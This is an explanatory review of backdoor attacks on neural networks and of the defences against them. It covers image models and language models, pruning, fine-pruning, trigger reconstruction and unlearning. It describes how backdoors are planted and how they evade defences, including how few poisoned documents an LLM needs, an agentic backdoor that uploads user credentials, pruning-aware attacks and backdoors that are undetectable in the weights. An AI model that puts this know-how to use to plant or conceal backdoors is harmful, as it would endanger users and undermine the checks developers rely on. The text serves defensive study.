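# Localised and distributed backdoors, and the choice between pruning and unlearning

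## Backdoors, the cures for them, and what "localised" means

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean one, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The two broad ways to remove a backdoor are to cut out the parts of the network that carry it or to train the network further until the behaviour goes away. Which works depends a good deal on where in the network the behaviour is located.

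In the classic example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pasted a small yellow square onto copies of stop-sign photographs, labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training data of a sign detector. The trained detector classified about 90% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean data. When the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

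This works because training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part acts on the next, until the outputs match the labels. The doctored copies differ from the clean images only in the square, so the network can fit both sets if the square overrides everything else. Training on the clean images keeps the network's behaviour normal when the square is absent.

An attacker who could redesign the network could add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the main output. Gu and colleagues point out that the customer usually fixes the design, so the detector has to be encoded in the weights of the customer's network, and where it ends up depends on training. In a model that read handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters dedicated to detecting the trigger. They found no such filters in the traffic-sign model, but three groups of neurons in a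 late layer fired only when the trigger was present.

### How little poison is enough

Language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of that text, which for a large model means an impractical amount. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens (words or pieces of words). These documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal prose otherwise.

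The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but failed with 100. The team measured success by perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, token by token. A rise of 50 means visibly degraded text, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

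The same pattern held when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the result. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor. This would fit their observation that attacks needed more poisoned samples in total when many of them fell into the same update.

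Anthropic, one of the organisations behind the study, describes the result as one about "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors", and the restriction matters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained a tool-using model to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, whether the backdoor installed again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, but it never installed with fewer than about 750. Clean data also helped keep the backdoor from firing without its trigger. Among backdoored models, 31 of 36 fired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger when poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

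In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a comparable behaviour, running an attacker's command, by poisoning the raw web text from which a model first learns. With 2,500 poisoned documents, a 4-billion-parameter model ran the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, counting any prompt where it did so at least once in 32 tries. With 200 times as much poisoned data, the figure rose to 20%. So 250 poisoned documents are not always enough.

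Later training on clean data weakens some backdoors but not others. Souly and colleagues saw a language-switching backdoor fade slowly under continued clean training, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Hu and colleagues saw no such decline with their strongest trigger, a word that occurs naturally in file paths. The attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of the clean training that turned the model into an assistant, and on 92.7% after the last.

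### What a cure must do, and what it needs

Researchers judge a cure by two measures. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted, should fall, ideally to zero. Clean performance, how well the model does its ordinary task without the trigger, should hold. A cure has to achieve both, because wiping the network would be enough to lower the ASR and leaving it untouched would be enough to keep clean performance. A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure both, but a defender who lacks the trigger can measure only clean performance and so cannot tell when they have pruned enough, as Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) observe in *Fine-Pruning*.

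Pruning removes units from a network. A unit here is any part that can be switched off: a single weight, a neuron, a channel (in an image network, a set of neurons that detect the same feature at every position), an attention head (a component of a language model that moves information between words) or a whole layer. Any count of units depends on which kind is counted. For instance, when Liu and colleagues write about pruning a neuron, they mean removing an entire channel.

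Pruning removes chosen units permanently or sets them to zero. Ablation is the same operation done as an experiment, to see what depends on a unit. Pruning requires the fewest resources of any cure, since the defender needs only some clean inputs and a way to run the network on them.

Fine-tuning is further training on clean data with correct answers. It requires no special knowledge of the backdoor, but it does require enough computing power to train the network, though far less than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, a well-known image network, within an hour, whereas full training can take more than six days.

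Unlearning is further training aimed at the backdoor itself. It also requires the trigger, or a good estimate of it, because the model trains on triggered inputs paired with correct outputs. For a language model, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) inserts the trigger into an ordinary document and keeps the original continuation, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger.

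A defender who doesn't have the trigger can try to reconstruct it from the model. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) describes a procedure for images that stamps the reconstructed trigger onto clean pictures, keeps their true labels and trains on the result. The reconstruction was compact enough for this in about 71% of the settings tested. When it was spread diffusely over the whole image, the procedure used ordinary fine-tuning instead. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lists another option, adversarial training, which makes a model more robust to deliberately altered inputs but often reduces accuracy in its plain form.

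### Three questions in one word

"Localised" has several senses, and a backdoor may be localised in one but not another. Concentration is how few units must be removed to stop the backdoor. Separability is the extent to which those units can be removed without harming clean performance. Findability is whether a defender who lacks the trigger can identify them.

A toy example shows how the first two can differ. An image classifier has a layer with 100 channels, and the trigger adds 10 points to the score of the attacker's target class. Without the trigger, the correct class leads the target by 4, so on a triggered image the target wins by 6. A cure has to make that margin negative while keeping the correct class well ahead on clean images.

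| How the channels share the work | Target's margin on triggered images after k cuts | Right class's lead on clean images after k cuts | Cuts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel carries the whole 10; the lead comes from elsewhere | 6, then −4 once that channel goes | 4 | 1 |
| 100 dedicated channels carry 0.1 each; the lead comes from elsewhere | 6 − 0.1k | 4 | 61 |
| The same 100 channels carry both the 10 and the lead of 4, in equal shares | 0.06 × (100 − k) | 0.04 × (100 − k) | no number works |

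With 100 dedicated channels, 60 cuts produce a tie, and the 61st stops the trigger from changing the output. This doesn't reduce clean performance, because those channels did nothing else. The backdoor is spread across many channels but is perfectly separable. With shared channels, each cut takes 0.1 from the trigger's push and 0.04 from the lead, so the ratio stays at 10 to 4 down to the last channel. Pruning then weakens the backdoor and the model's competence together and never cures the model.

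Equal shares are an extreme case. More generally, channel *i* carries *t* points of the trigger's push and *c* points of the lead, where both amounts are non-negative and vary between channels. Pruning succeeds only if the surviving channels carry more lead than push in total, which requires at least one channel with *c* greater than *t*. Even then, the remaining lead may be too small to be useful. A backdoor can also be concentrated without being separable. If a single channel carries all 10 points of push and all 4 points of lead, pruning it removes both. Liu and colleagues deliberately built something close to this by packing both behaviours into the same small set of neurons.

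Further training is free of this constraint, at least in principle. It changes the weights inside a channel, so it can shrink the 0.1 and leave the 0.04 alone. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, give evidence that real networks allow it. They took backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and trained each a little further on 2,000 triggered images with the attacker's labels, which strengthened the backdoor. They recorded how every weight moved and then pushed the original weights the opposite way:

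$$\hat{\theta} = \theta_b - \alpha\,(\theta_{b+t} - \theta_b)$$

Here $\theta_b$ stands for the backdoored weights, $\theta_{b+t}$ for the weights after the extra training, and $\alpha$ for the size of the step back. On ImageNet-1K photographs, with a square patch as the trigger, ASR fell from 93.6% to 2.0% and clean accuracy from 67.2% to 63.9%. That backdoor was largely separable as a direction through all the weights, but the result does not show whether any set of channels would have isolated it. The method needs the trigger or a reconstruction of it.

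### Units that respond, units that are necessary, units that suffice

Counting the units that "carry" a backdoor requires a test for whether a unit carries it, and the usual tests measure different things. A unit responds to the trigger if its activity changes when the trigger appears. A unit is necessary if removing it stops the backdoor, and sufficient if activating it without the trigger produces the backdoor behaviour.

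In the toy layer, a single channel that carries all 10 points is responsive, necessary and sufficient. If two channels carry 5 points each, either is sufficient, because 5 beats the lead of 4, and so neither is necessary. If the 10 points are split evenly among 100 channels, every channel responds, but none is necessary or sufficient alone, and any 41 of them together are sufficient. An experimenter who switched them off one at a time would see the margin fall only from 6 to 5.9 and might conclude that no channel mattered.

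*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to show why breaking a part and restoring it can give different results. Activation patching copies a unit's activity from one run of a model into another. If a behaviour needs both part A and part B, breaking either one stops it, but restoring only one when both are broken doesn't bring it back. If either part is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one changes nothing. In real networks, some components do little until another fails, then partly take over its work. In one case the paper cites, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss, so ablating the original part would have shown less than a third of its effect.

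The two kinds of test can disagree even without backups. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) analyses a model much like the toy layer, in which several carriers add to a running sum. Copying a carrier's activity between two runs shifts the final score by the difference between its levels in those runs, while deleting the carrier shifts the score by its full level in the current run. Neither shift limits the size of the other, and Khemais constructs cases in which copying any one carrier can flip the decision but no single deletion does. A count of "important" units is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which intervention produced it.

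A real backdoor shows the same split. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose makers planted harmless triggers. One three-word phrase makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. The paper uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express a model's activity at one point as a sum of a few "features" drawn from a large dictionary. A feature is a pattern of activity spread over many neurons, but researchers can switch it on or off like any other unit.

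In the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in an attention component detected the French trigger with no misses and no false alarms. Removing the features selected in that component had no effect on the backdoor, and switching them on produced French about 1% of the time. But in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, removing a selected set of features cut the rate of French after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and switching on a single feature produced French on 89% of prompts with no trigger.

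German gave a third result. Removing the selected features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but in a layer-by-layer search, switching features on never produced German more than 1% of the time. The features were needed as a group, and no single one could start the behaviour. Antoun and colleagues suggest the difference may arise because German made up under 1% of the model's training data. The perfect detector would have been the wrong feature to prune.

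### Finding the units without the trigger

Those experiments relied on knowing the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can observe the toy layer only on clean images, where a dedicated backdoor channel looks the same as a channel that does nothing. If the defender cuts channels in random order, it would take about 50 cuts on average to reach the single channel that carries the 10. The defender can reach it in fewer cuts by starting with the channels that stay dormant on clean images, provided the backdoor is among them.

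Antoun and colleagues came closer to the defender's position by training autoencoders on text with every trigger removed. Some of the resulting features could still switch the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. The researchers had therefore found features that control the output language, but they had not isolated the path from the trigger to those features. They also had an advantage over a real defender, because they still used triggered prompts to rank the features.

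A concentrated backdoor isn't necessarily easy to find either. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in a small share of the columns of weights in an image classifier's final layers. They alter these columns along a secret direction that involves only a few of each layer's inputs, and mask the change with random noise. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a harmless one with the same kind of noise is at least as hard as detecting a slight extra spread in a cloud of random points along an unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Researchers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this known statistical problem at the settings used, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a defender who could inspect every weight still could not reliably identify the altered columns, because doing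 so would reveal that the model had a backdoor.

The attack succeeded more than 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images, and three published detectors did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning, which needs no search, weakened the backdoor, but Choudhary and colleagues did not consider it a reliable defence because its effect varied too much across models and datasets.

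## The 2018 pruning experiments on face, speech and traffic-sign models

The idea of removing a backdoor by pruning came from Gu and colleagues' stop-sign work. They had averaged each neuron's activity in the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network, once over clean images and once over triggered ones. Three groups of neurons fired only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the activity of the others.

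A neuron can respond to a trigger without causing the misbehaviour. In their next experiment, they multiplied the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the trigger by a factor, then retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs, as a customer reusing the model might. Without amplification, the Swedish model classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered signs correctly. With a factor of 20 the figures were 68.3% and 45.1%, and with a factor of 100 they were 59.4% and 30.8%. Accuracy fell faster on triggered signs, as one would expect if these neurons carried the backdoor. It also fell on clean signs, so the neurons must have been at least somewhat active on those too, at least once their input weights had grown.

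Liu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on BadNets, reasoned that a network able to learn a backdoor without losing accuracy must have spare capacity. If the backdoor uses neurons that stay dormant on ordinary inputs, a defender can prune those neurons without knowing the trigger.

### Three models and three triggers

They tested this on three attacks that other researchers had published. The first was on face recognition. They took 100 images each of 1,283 people, pasted a particular pair of sunglasses onto the faces of 180 of them, and labelled those faces as one target person. The trained network, a face-recognition design called DeepID, then identified anyone wearing the sunglasses as the target. Its ASR was 100% and its clean accuracy was 97.8%. The sunglasses attack comes from *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), which considers a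 scenario where an insider adds between a few and a few tens of images to the training set of an office badge system. The 2018 version used far more poisoned images.

The speech model was an AlexNet trained on 3,000 recordings of spoken digits and 300 more with an added noise pattern. Each noisy recording was labelled as the next digit up, with nine becoming zero. Accuracy on clean recordings was 99% and the attack success rate was 77%, making this the least reliable of the three backdoors before any defence was applied.

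The traffic-sign model was Faster R-CNN, a network that locates signs in a road scene and sorts them into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a Post-it note. Each of the 6,889 training images got a triggered copy with a randomly chosen wrong label, so half the training set was poisoned. Any mistake counted as a success for this attacker, and the ASR therefore has a different definition:

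$$\text{ASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy on triggered signs}}{\text{accuracy on clean signs}}$$

The model had a clean accuracy of 85% and an ASR of 99.2%.

### Cutting the quietest channels first

The pruning procedure has four steps:

1. Run the network on clean validation inputs and record the average activity of each channel in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the channel with the lowest average.
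3. Measure accuracy on the clean validation inputs again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, here four percentage points.

Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer because later layers encode features sparsely, so removing a channel there has a larger effect. The choice also suits the traffic-sign network, where Gu and colleagues had found no dedicated trigger filters in the first layer. Gu and colleagues suggested that the trigger detector might form gradually over several layers because signs appear at many sizes and angles.

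The four-point limit was still in use in 2026, when *Temporal Poisoning* applied it to spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. The pruning removed about 1% of a layer at a time.

Pruning went through roughly three phases. The first channels removed were inactive on both clean and triggered inputs, so neither clean accuracy nor ASR changed. The next channels responded to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so removing them lowered the ASR while clean accuracy held. In the last phase, pruning removed channels that were active on clean inputs. Clean accuracy began to drop, and the stopping rule ended the pruning.

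By that point the ASR had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. In all three models, the ASR fell sharply only after pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's channels, when clean accuracy was still close to its original level. In the previous section's terms, these backdoors were largely separable, but the channels that carried them were hard to identify.

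The 35% attack success rate for traffic signs is less bad than it looks next to the other two. If a pruned network misreads a sign because a Post-it covers part of it, the error counts as a successful attack even if no trace of the backdoor remains.

### Why a small backdoor can need so many cuts

Pruning removes channels in an order that depends only on their activity on clean inputs, and on those inputs a backdoor channel looks like an idle one, as in the toy layer. The figure of 82% of the channels is therefore not evidence that the backdoor was spread over most of the layer.

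The last convolutional layer of the speech model has 256 channels, so 68% to 82% of it would be about 174 to 210 channels. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 56 of the 256 do ordinary work, 190 are idle on every input and 10 carry the backdoor. On clean inputs, 200 channels look equally silent. If the defender removes silent channels in random order, the expected number of cuts before the last backdoor channel goes is

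$$\frac{b\,(m+1)}{b+1}$$

where $m$ is the number of silent channels and $b$ the number of those that carry the backdoor. With $m = 200$ and $b = 10$ this gives about 183 cuts, or 71% of the layer. If the backdoor channels flicker slightly on clean inputs, they rank behind all the idle ones, and the last of them goes at cut 200, or 78% of the layer. The three phases that Liu and colleagues describe fit this second version better. A defender who knew the trigger could have done the job with 10 cuts, about 4%.

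So the 68% to 82% mostly measures how much of the layer was idle, which was probably most of it. In a second set of backdoored networks, described below, about 84% of the neurons in the face model's last convolutional layer stayed dormant on both clean and triggered inputs. Clean and backdoor activity together occupied 3% of the layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network.

It is harder to say how concentrated the original backdoors were. Liu and colleagues published maps of average activity in which the face model's backdoor neurons stand out clearly, but the maps don't show how few neurons would have had to be pruned to disable the backdoor. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey of methods for removing backdoors, describes the backdoor neurons as a small subset of filters but warns against generalising. In later measurements on other image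 models, most filters reacted at least a little to the trigger, and the filters did not fall into two distinct groups.

A defender without the trigger can't see the attack success rate collapse, so the procedure keeps pruning until clean accuracy drops. This is safe only if every important backdoor channel is less active on clean inputs than the channels needed for clean accuracy.

### When clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons

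Liu and colleagues then showed that an attacker can break this condition. In their pruning-aware attack, clean and triggered inputs activated the same neurons, and pruning failed on all three models.

In the face model, clean accuracy fell before the ASR did, and was below 23% by the time the ASR came down. In the speech model, the two declined together, and lowering the ASR to 13% now reduced clean accuracy by 55 points, compared with about 4 before. In the traffic-sign model, the ASR remained high while clean accuracy dropped, as in the shared-channel case from the toy example, where no amount of pruning helps.

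A backdoor can share neurons with normal behaviour partly because a neuron's output in these networks can take any value from zero upwards. The backdoor can therefore depend on how strongly a neuron fires rather than on whether it fires. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs activate. A search for neurons that are silent on clean data would miss both kinds of backdoor.

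A backdoor and ordinary behaviour can also share neurons without anyone arranging it. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) trained a network with five fully connected layers of 512 neurons each to recognise attacks in internet traffic. Changing a counter in a connection's first packet by one triggered the backdoor, which made the network classify an attack as harmless. They tried pruning the least active neurons in all layers, in only the last layer and in only the first. None of these removed the backdoor, and pruning too many neurons reduced ordinary accuracy.

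To find out why, they computed how closely each neuron's activity tracked the presence of the trigger. They found many intermediate values throughout the pruning order and concluded that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. Under the 2018 explanation, the neurons pruned early would have tracked the trigger closely and the later ones hardly at all. They used a different kind of network with a much simpler input, so the result doesn't contradict the face, speech and traffic-sign experiments. It does mean that dormant backdoor neurons occur in some trained networks but aren't a general feature of backdoors.

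An attacker can also deliberately spread a backdoor across so many neurons that pruning misses it. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that this works against several kinds of pruning.

### Fine-tuning alone, and after pruning

Liu and colleagues recommended pruning first and then fine-tuning on clean data, a defence they named fine-pruning. They compared it with fine-tuning alone on both sets of backdoored models. Each cell below gives the ASR, followed by clean accuracy in brackets.

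| Model and attack | No cure | Fine-tuning | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face, ordinary attack | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Face, pruning-aware attack | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
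| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

The combination lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and raised it on traffic signs. The 28.8% attack success rate, as the paper defines it, means that the repaired network still classified about 62% of triggered signs correctly.

Fine-tuning alone did poorly against the ordinary attack on speech and traffic signs, which Liu and colleagues explain by how training adjusts weights. Write a neuron's output as $a = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is its input, $w$ its weights and $b$ a constant. Training adjusts $w$ in proportion to how much a small change in $w$ would change the error. If $w \cdot x + b$ is negative, a small change in $w$ leaves the output at zero, so $w$ is not adjusted. The weights leading out of the neuron don't change either, because their adjustments are proportional to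 $a$. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't change a neuron that outputs zero on every clean input, and the backdoor survives. Pruning removes these neurons, so the two methods complement each other.

The face model fits this account less well. Its backdoor neurons stood out clearly in the activity maps, yet fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR to zero. Perhaps fine-tuning changed the earlier layers, which clean faces do use, enough that the sunglasses no longer activated the dormant neurons. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

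Fine-tuning alone should work against the pruning-aware attack, because clean inputs activate the neurons that carry the backdoor, so training can change them. Liu and colleagues write that fine-tuning and fine-pruning do equally well against this attack. That is true for faces and roughly true for traffic signs, but on speech they report an attack success rate of 52.0% after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning. Pruning evidently helped on speech, even though it had failed to remove the backdoor on its own. It may have removed some of the shared neurons before the stopping rule halted it.

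"Fine-Pruning: Defending Against Backdooring Attacks on Deep Neural Networks" scores each defence by subtracting the attack success rate from clean accuracy. On speech, fine-pruning scored 0.968 against the ordinary attack and 0.986 against the pruning-aware one, while fine-tuning scored 0.555 and 0.468. On faces, the two defences scored almost the same. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would therefore choose fine-pruning of the two.

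Liu and colleagues offered no guarantee beyond their experimental results. Fine-tuning starts from weights the attacker chose, and the attacker might choose them so that training on clean data settles into a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, since in the limit fine-tuning would amount to training from scratch, but they did not say how much a defender would need.

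### The same cure on later attacks

Fine-pruning became a standard baseline, but its later results are mixed. Xu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers carrying 12 published backdoors, all with an initial attack success rate of at least 90%. Fine-pruning cut that rate to below 20% for five of them, left it above 93% for six, and lowered it only from 100% to 71.7% for BadNets. Clean accuracy fell by little more than two points in the worst case, so it would not have alerted a defender to the backdoors that remained.

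The amount of poison in the training data seems to matter too. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, varied the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 from 0.1% to 10%. After fine-tuning or fine-pruning, the ASR generally rose with the share at first and then dropped steeply. In one attack they examined in detail, fine-tuning barely changed the neurons' activity when 5% of the data was poisoned but changed it a great deal at 10%. Before fine-tuning, the 5% model already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, which left few errors to correct, while the 10% model classified only 92% correctly.

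All three of the 2018 models were trained on heavily poisoned data, which may have made their backdoors easier to remove. But heavy poisoning can't be the main factor, because fine-tuning was least effective on the traffic-sign model, even though half of its training images carried the trigger.

*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested the 2018 defences on traffic signs more directly, applying them to three newer detectors with 100 clean images for the repair. The median attack success rate was 87.0% after pruning, 74.7% after pruning and fine-tuning, and 72.2% after fine-tuning alone, so pruning before fine-tuning brought no benefit. Some of the attacks also altered the training objective, which made them a harder test than poisoned data alone.

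Heavier pruning didn't make the method work. For attacks that change an object's class, the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 50% only once the pruning level passed 50% to 70%, depending on the detector. By then clean performance had collapsed, and the detectors were no better at identifying triggered objects correctly. For attacks that make an object disappear from the detector's output, pruning raised the ASR, presumably because a damaged detector misses more objects anyway. On the traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues succeeded by fine-tuning on clean images they had altered to provoke the same kinds of error as a backdoor. The best version cut the median ASR to 3.7% and kept about 90% of clean performance, without access to the trigger.

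## Pruning and unlearning compared on the same models in 2019

The 2018 procedure pruned the least active channels because the defender had no trigger to test them with. In 2019, *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, showed how to reconstruct a trigger from the backdoored model. A defender can use the reconstructed trigger to find and prune the neurons that respond to it, or to retrain the model to ignore it. The paper tested both methods on the same six models, which was the first direct comparison of pruning with unlearning.

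### Reconstructing a trigger

If a traffic-sign model has a backdoor targeting the "speed limit" label, a small patch is enough to make it give every image that label, whereas in a clean model this takes a large change to the images. For each label, Wang and colleagues therefore searched for the smallest patch that makes the model give every image that label.

A patch has two parts, a pattern $\Delta$ that holds the colours and a mask $m$ that sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Adding it to an image $x$ gives

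$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}$$

for the pixel at position $i,j$ and colour channel $c$. A mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, 0 leaves it alone, and values in between blend the two. Writing $A(x, m, \Delta)$ for the patched image, the search solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over a set of clean images. The first term is the model's error if the label under test, $y_t$, were the right answer, so making it small means finding a patch that produces that label. The second term is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels covered. The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two, and the researchers adjusted it during the search so that the patch still worked on more than 99% of the images. The method is ordinary gradient descent, as in training, except that it adjusts the patch and leaves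 the model's weights fixed.

This yields one patch per label. The method flagged a label if its mask was more than two units smaller than the median, where a unit is the typical distance from the median, scaled to match a standard deviation. All six backdoored models had a flagged label, and none of the clean versions did. The method also wrongly flagged 23 labels in one face model and one label in another. For a model with 1,283 labels, the full search took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, or 1.3 hours if it dropped unpromising labels early.

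The search depends on the trigger being small. Detection failed when the white square on 32-by-32-pixel traffic signs was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, because the patch for the attacker's label was no longer unusually small.

### Two ways of planting the backdoor

Four of the six models had BadNets-style backdoors. These models recognised handwritten digits, German traffic signs, the faces of 1,283 people (YouTube Face) and the faces of 65 people (PubFig). The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner that covered about 1% of the image, and 10% to 20% of the training data was poisoned. The ASR was at least 97% for each model.

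The other two were face models that Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, had made by a different route. (This is a different group from the one behind fine-pruning.) Their attacker downloads a finished model and has none of its training data. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose a few internal neurons that the pixels in the trigger's region can easily influence.
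2. Adjust those pixels until the chosen neurons fire strongly. In the paper's example, one neuron's value goes from 0.1 to 10.
3. Make a substitute training image for each person by altering an average face until the model confidently assigns it that person's name.
4. Retrain only the layers after the chosen neurons, using the substitute images with and without the trigger.

The first of these models had a square trigger and the second had a watermark, each covering 7% of the image. The attack lowered accuracy from 77.2% in the clean model to 70.8% and 71.4% in the two backdoored versions.

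The reconstructed triggers reflected this difference. On the BadNets models, they appeared in the same corner as the real square and were usually about the same size. On traffic signs, for example, the reconstruction covered about 15 pixels and the real trigger 16. On the Trojan Attack models, they appeared elsewhere in the image, looked different and were much smaller than the real triggers. For the square trigger, the reconstruction covered the equivalent of 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the real one. The reconstructed triggers still produced the attacker's label almost every time.

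### Pruning the neurons that respond most

To choose which neurons to prune, Wang and colleagues ran clean images and images with the reconstructed trigger through each model, then ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activity differed between the two. The attack still worked when they kept only the top 1% of these neurons and set the rest of the layer to zero. In the traffic-sign model, whose second-to-last layer has 512 neurons, that 1% is about 5 neurons, but stopping the attack required removing close to 30% of the layer, or about 150 neurons.

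They attribute this gap to redundancy, since lower-ranked neurons can still activate the backdoor once the top ones are gone. Redundancy is probably part of the explanation, but the sufficiency test is also easy to pass, because zeroing 99% of a layer removes most of the support for the correct class too. In the toy example where 100 channels share both jobs equally, a single surviving channel would still give the target 0.1 points against 0.04 for the correct class, so it would pass the test even though the backdoor is spread over the whole layer.

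The defender pruned neurons from the top of the ranking down and stopped when the model no longer responded to the reconstructed trigger. This gave the defender a stopping signal, which the 2018 procedure lacked. On traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons brought the ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 points. Pruning 10% to 30% gave similar results on the digit model and PubFig. Pruning worked less well on YouTube Face, where the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, which mix clean and backdoor activity. By the time the ASR was down to 1.6%, clean accuracy had dropped from 97.6% to 81.4%. In 2026, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* still lists such mixing as a main difficulty for pruning methods.

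Pruning the last convolutional layer instead solved the problem. In all four BadNets models, pruning at most 8% of that layer reduced the ASR to below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. The 2018 face model had the same DeepID design and also recognised 1,283 people, but its ASR fell only after pruning removed more than two thirds of the same layer. The comparison is loose because the triggers differed, but it supports the suspicion that most of the channels pruned in 2018 were idle and that a defender with a usable trigger needs to prune far fewer.

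The same procedure failed on the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger. Pruning 30% of the neurons left the reconstructed trigger working on 10.1% of images and the real one on 87.3%. A defender would have seen only the first number and concluded that the backdoor was nearly gone.

### One epoch of unlearning

For unlearning, Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training data, added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of those images and kept the correct labels. For PubFig, which has few images, they used all the training data. They then trained each model for one pass through this set. For comparison, they repeated the process with the attacker's real trigger and with clean images only. Each table cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) for the real trigger, with clean accuracy in brackets.

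| Model | No cure | Reconstructed trigger | Real trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.9% (98.5%) | 0.6% (97.7%) | 0.3% (97.8%) | 93.4% (97.4%) |
| Traffic signs | 97.4% (96.5%) | 0.1% (92.9%) | 0.2% (90.1%) | 95.7% (92.0%) |
| YouTube Face | 97.2% (97.5%) | 6.7% (97.9%) | 0.0% (97.9%) | 95.1% (97.8%) |
| PubFig | 97.0% (95.7%) | 6.1% (97.4%) | 1.4% (97.4%) | 93.3% (97.7%) |
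| Trojan Attack, square | 99.9% (70.8%) | 3.7% (79.2%) | 0.0% (79.6%) | 10.9% (79.5%) |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 97.6% (71.4%) | 0.0% (78.8%) | 0.0% (79.6%) | 0.0% (79.5%) |

Unlearning with the reconstructed trigger brought the attack success rate to 6.7% or less on every model. The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 points, on traffic signs. Extra training on clean images alone lowered accuracy there by 4.5 points, so the extra training probably caused the loss, not the triggered images.

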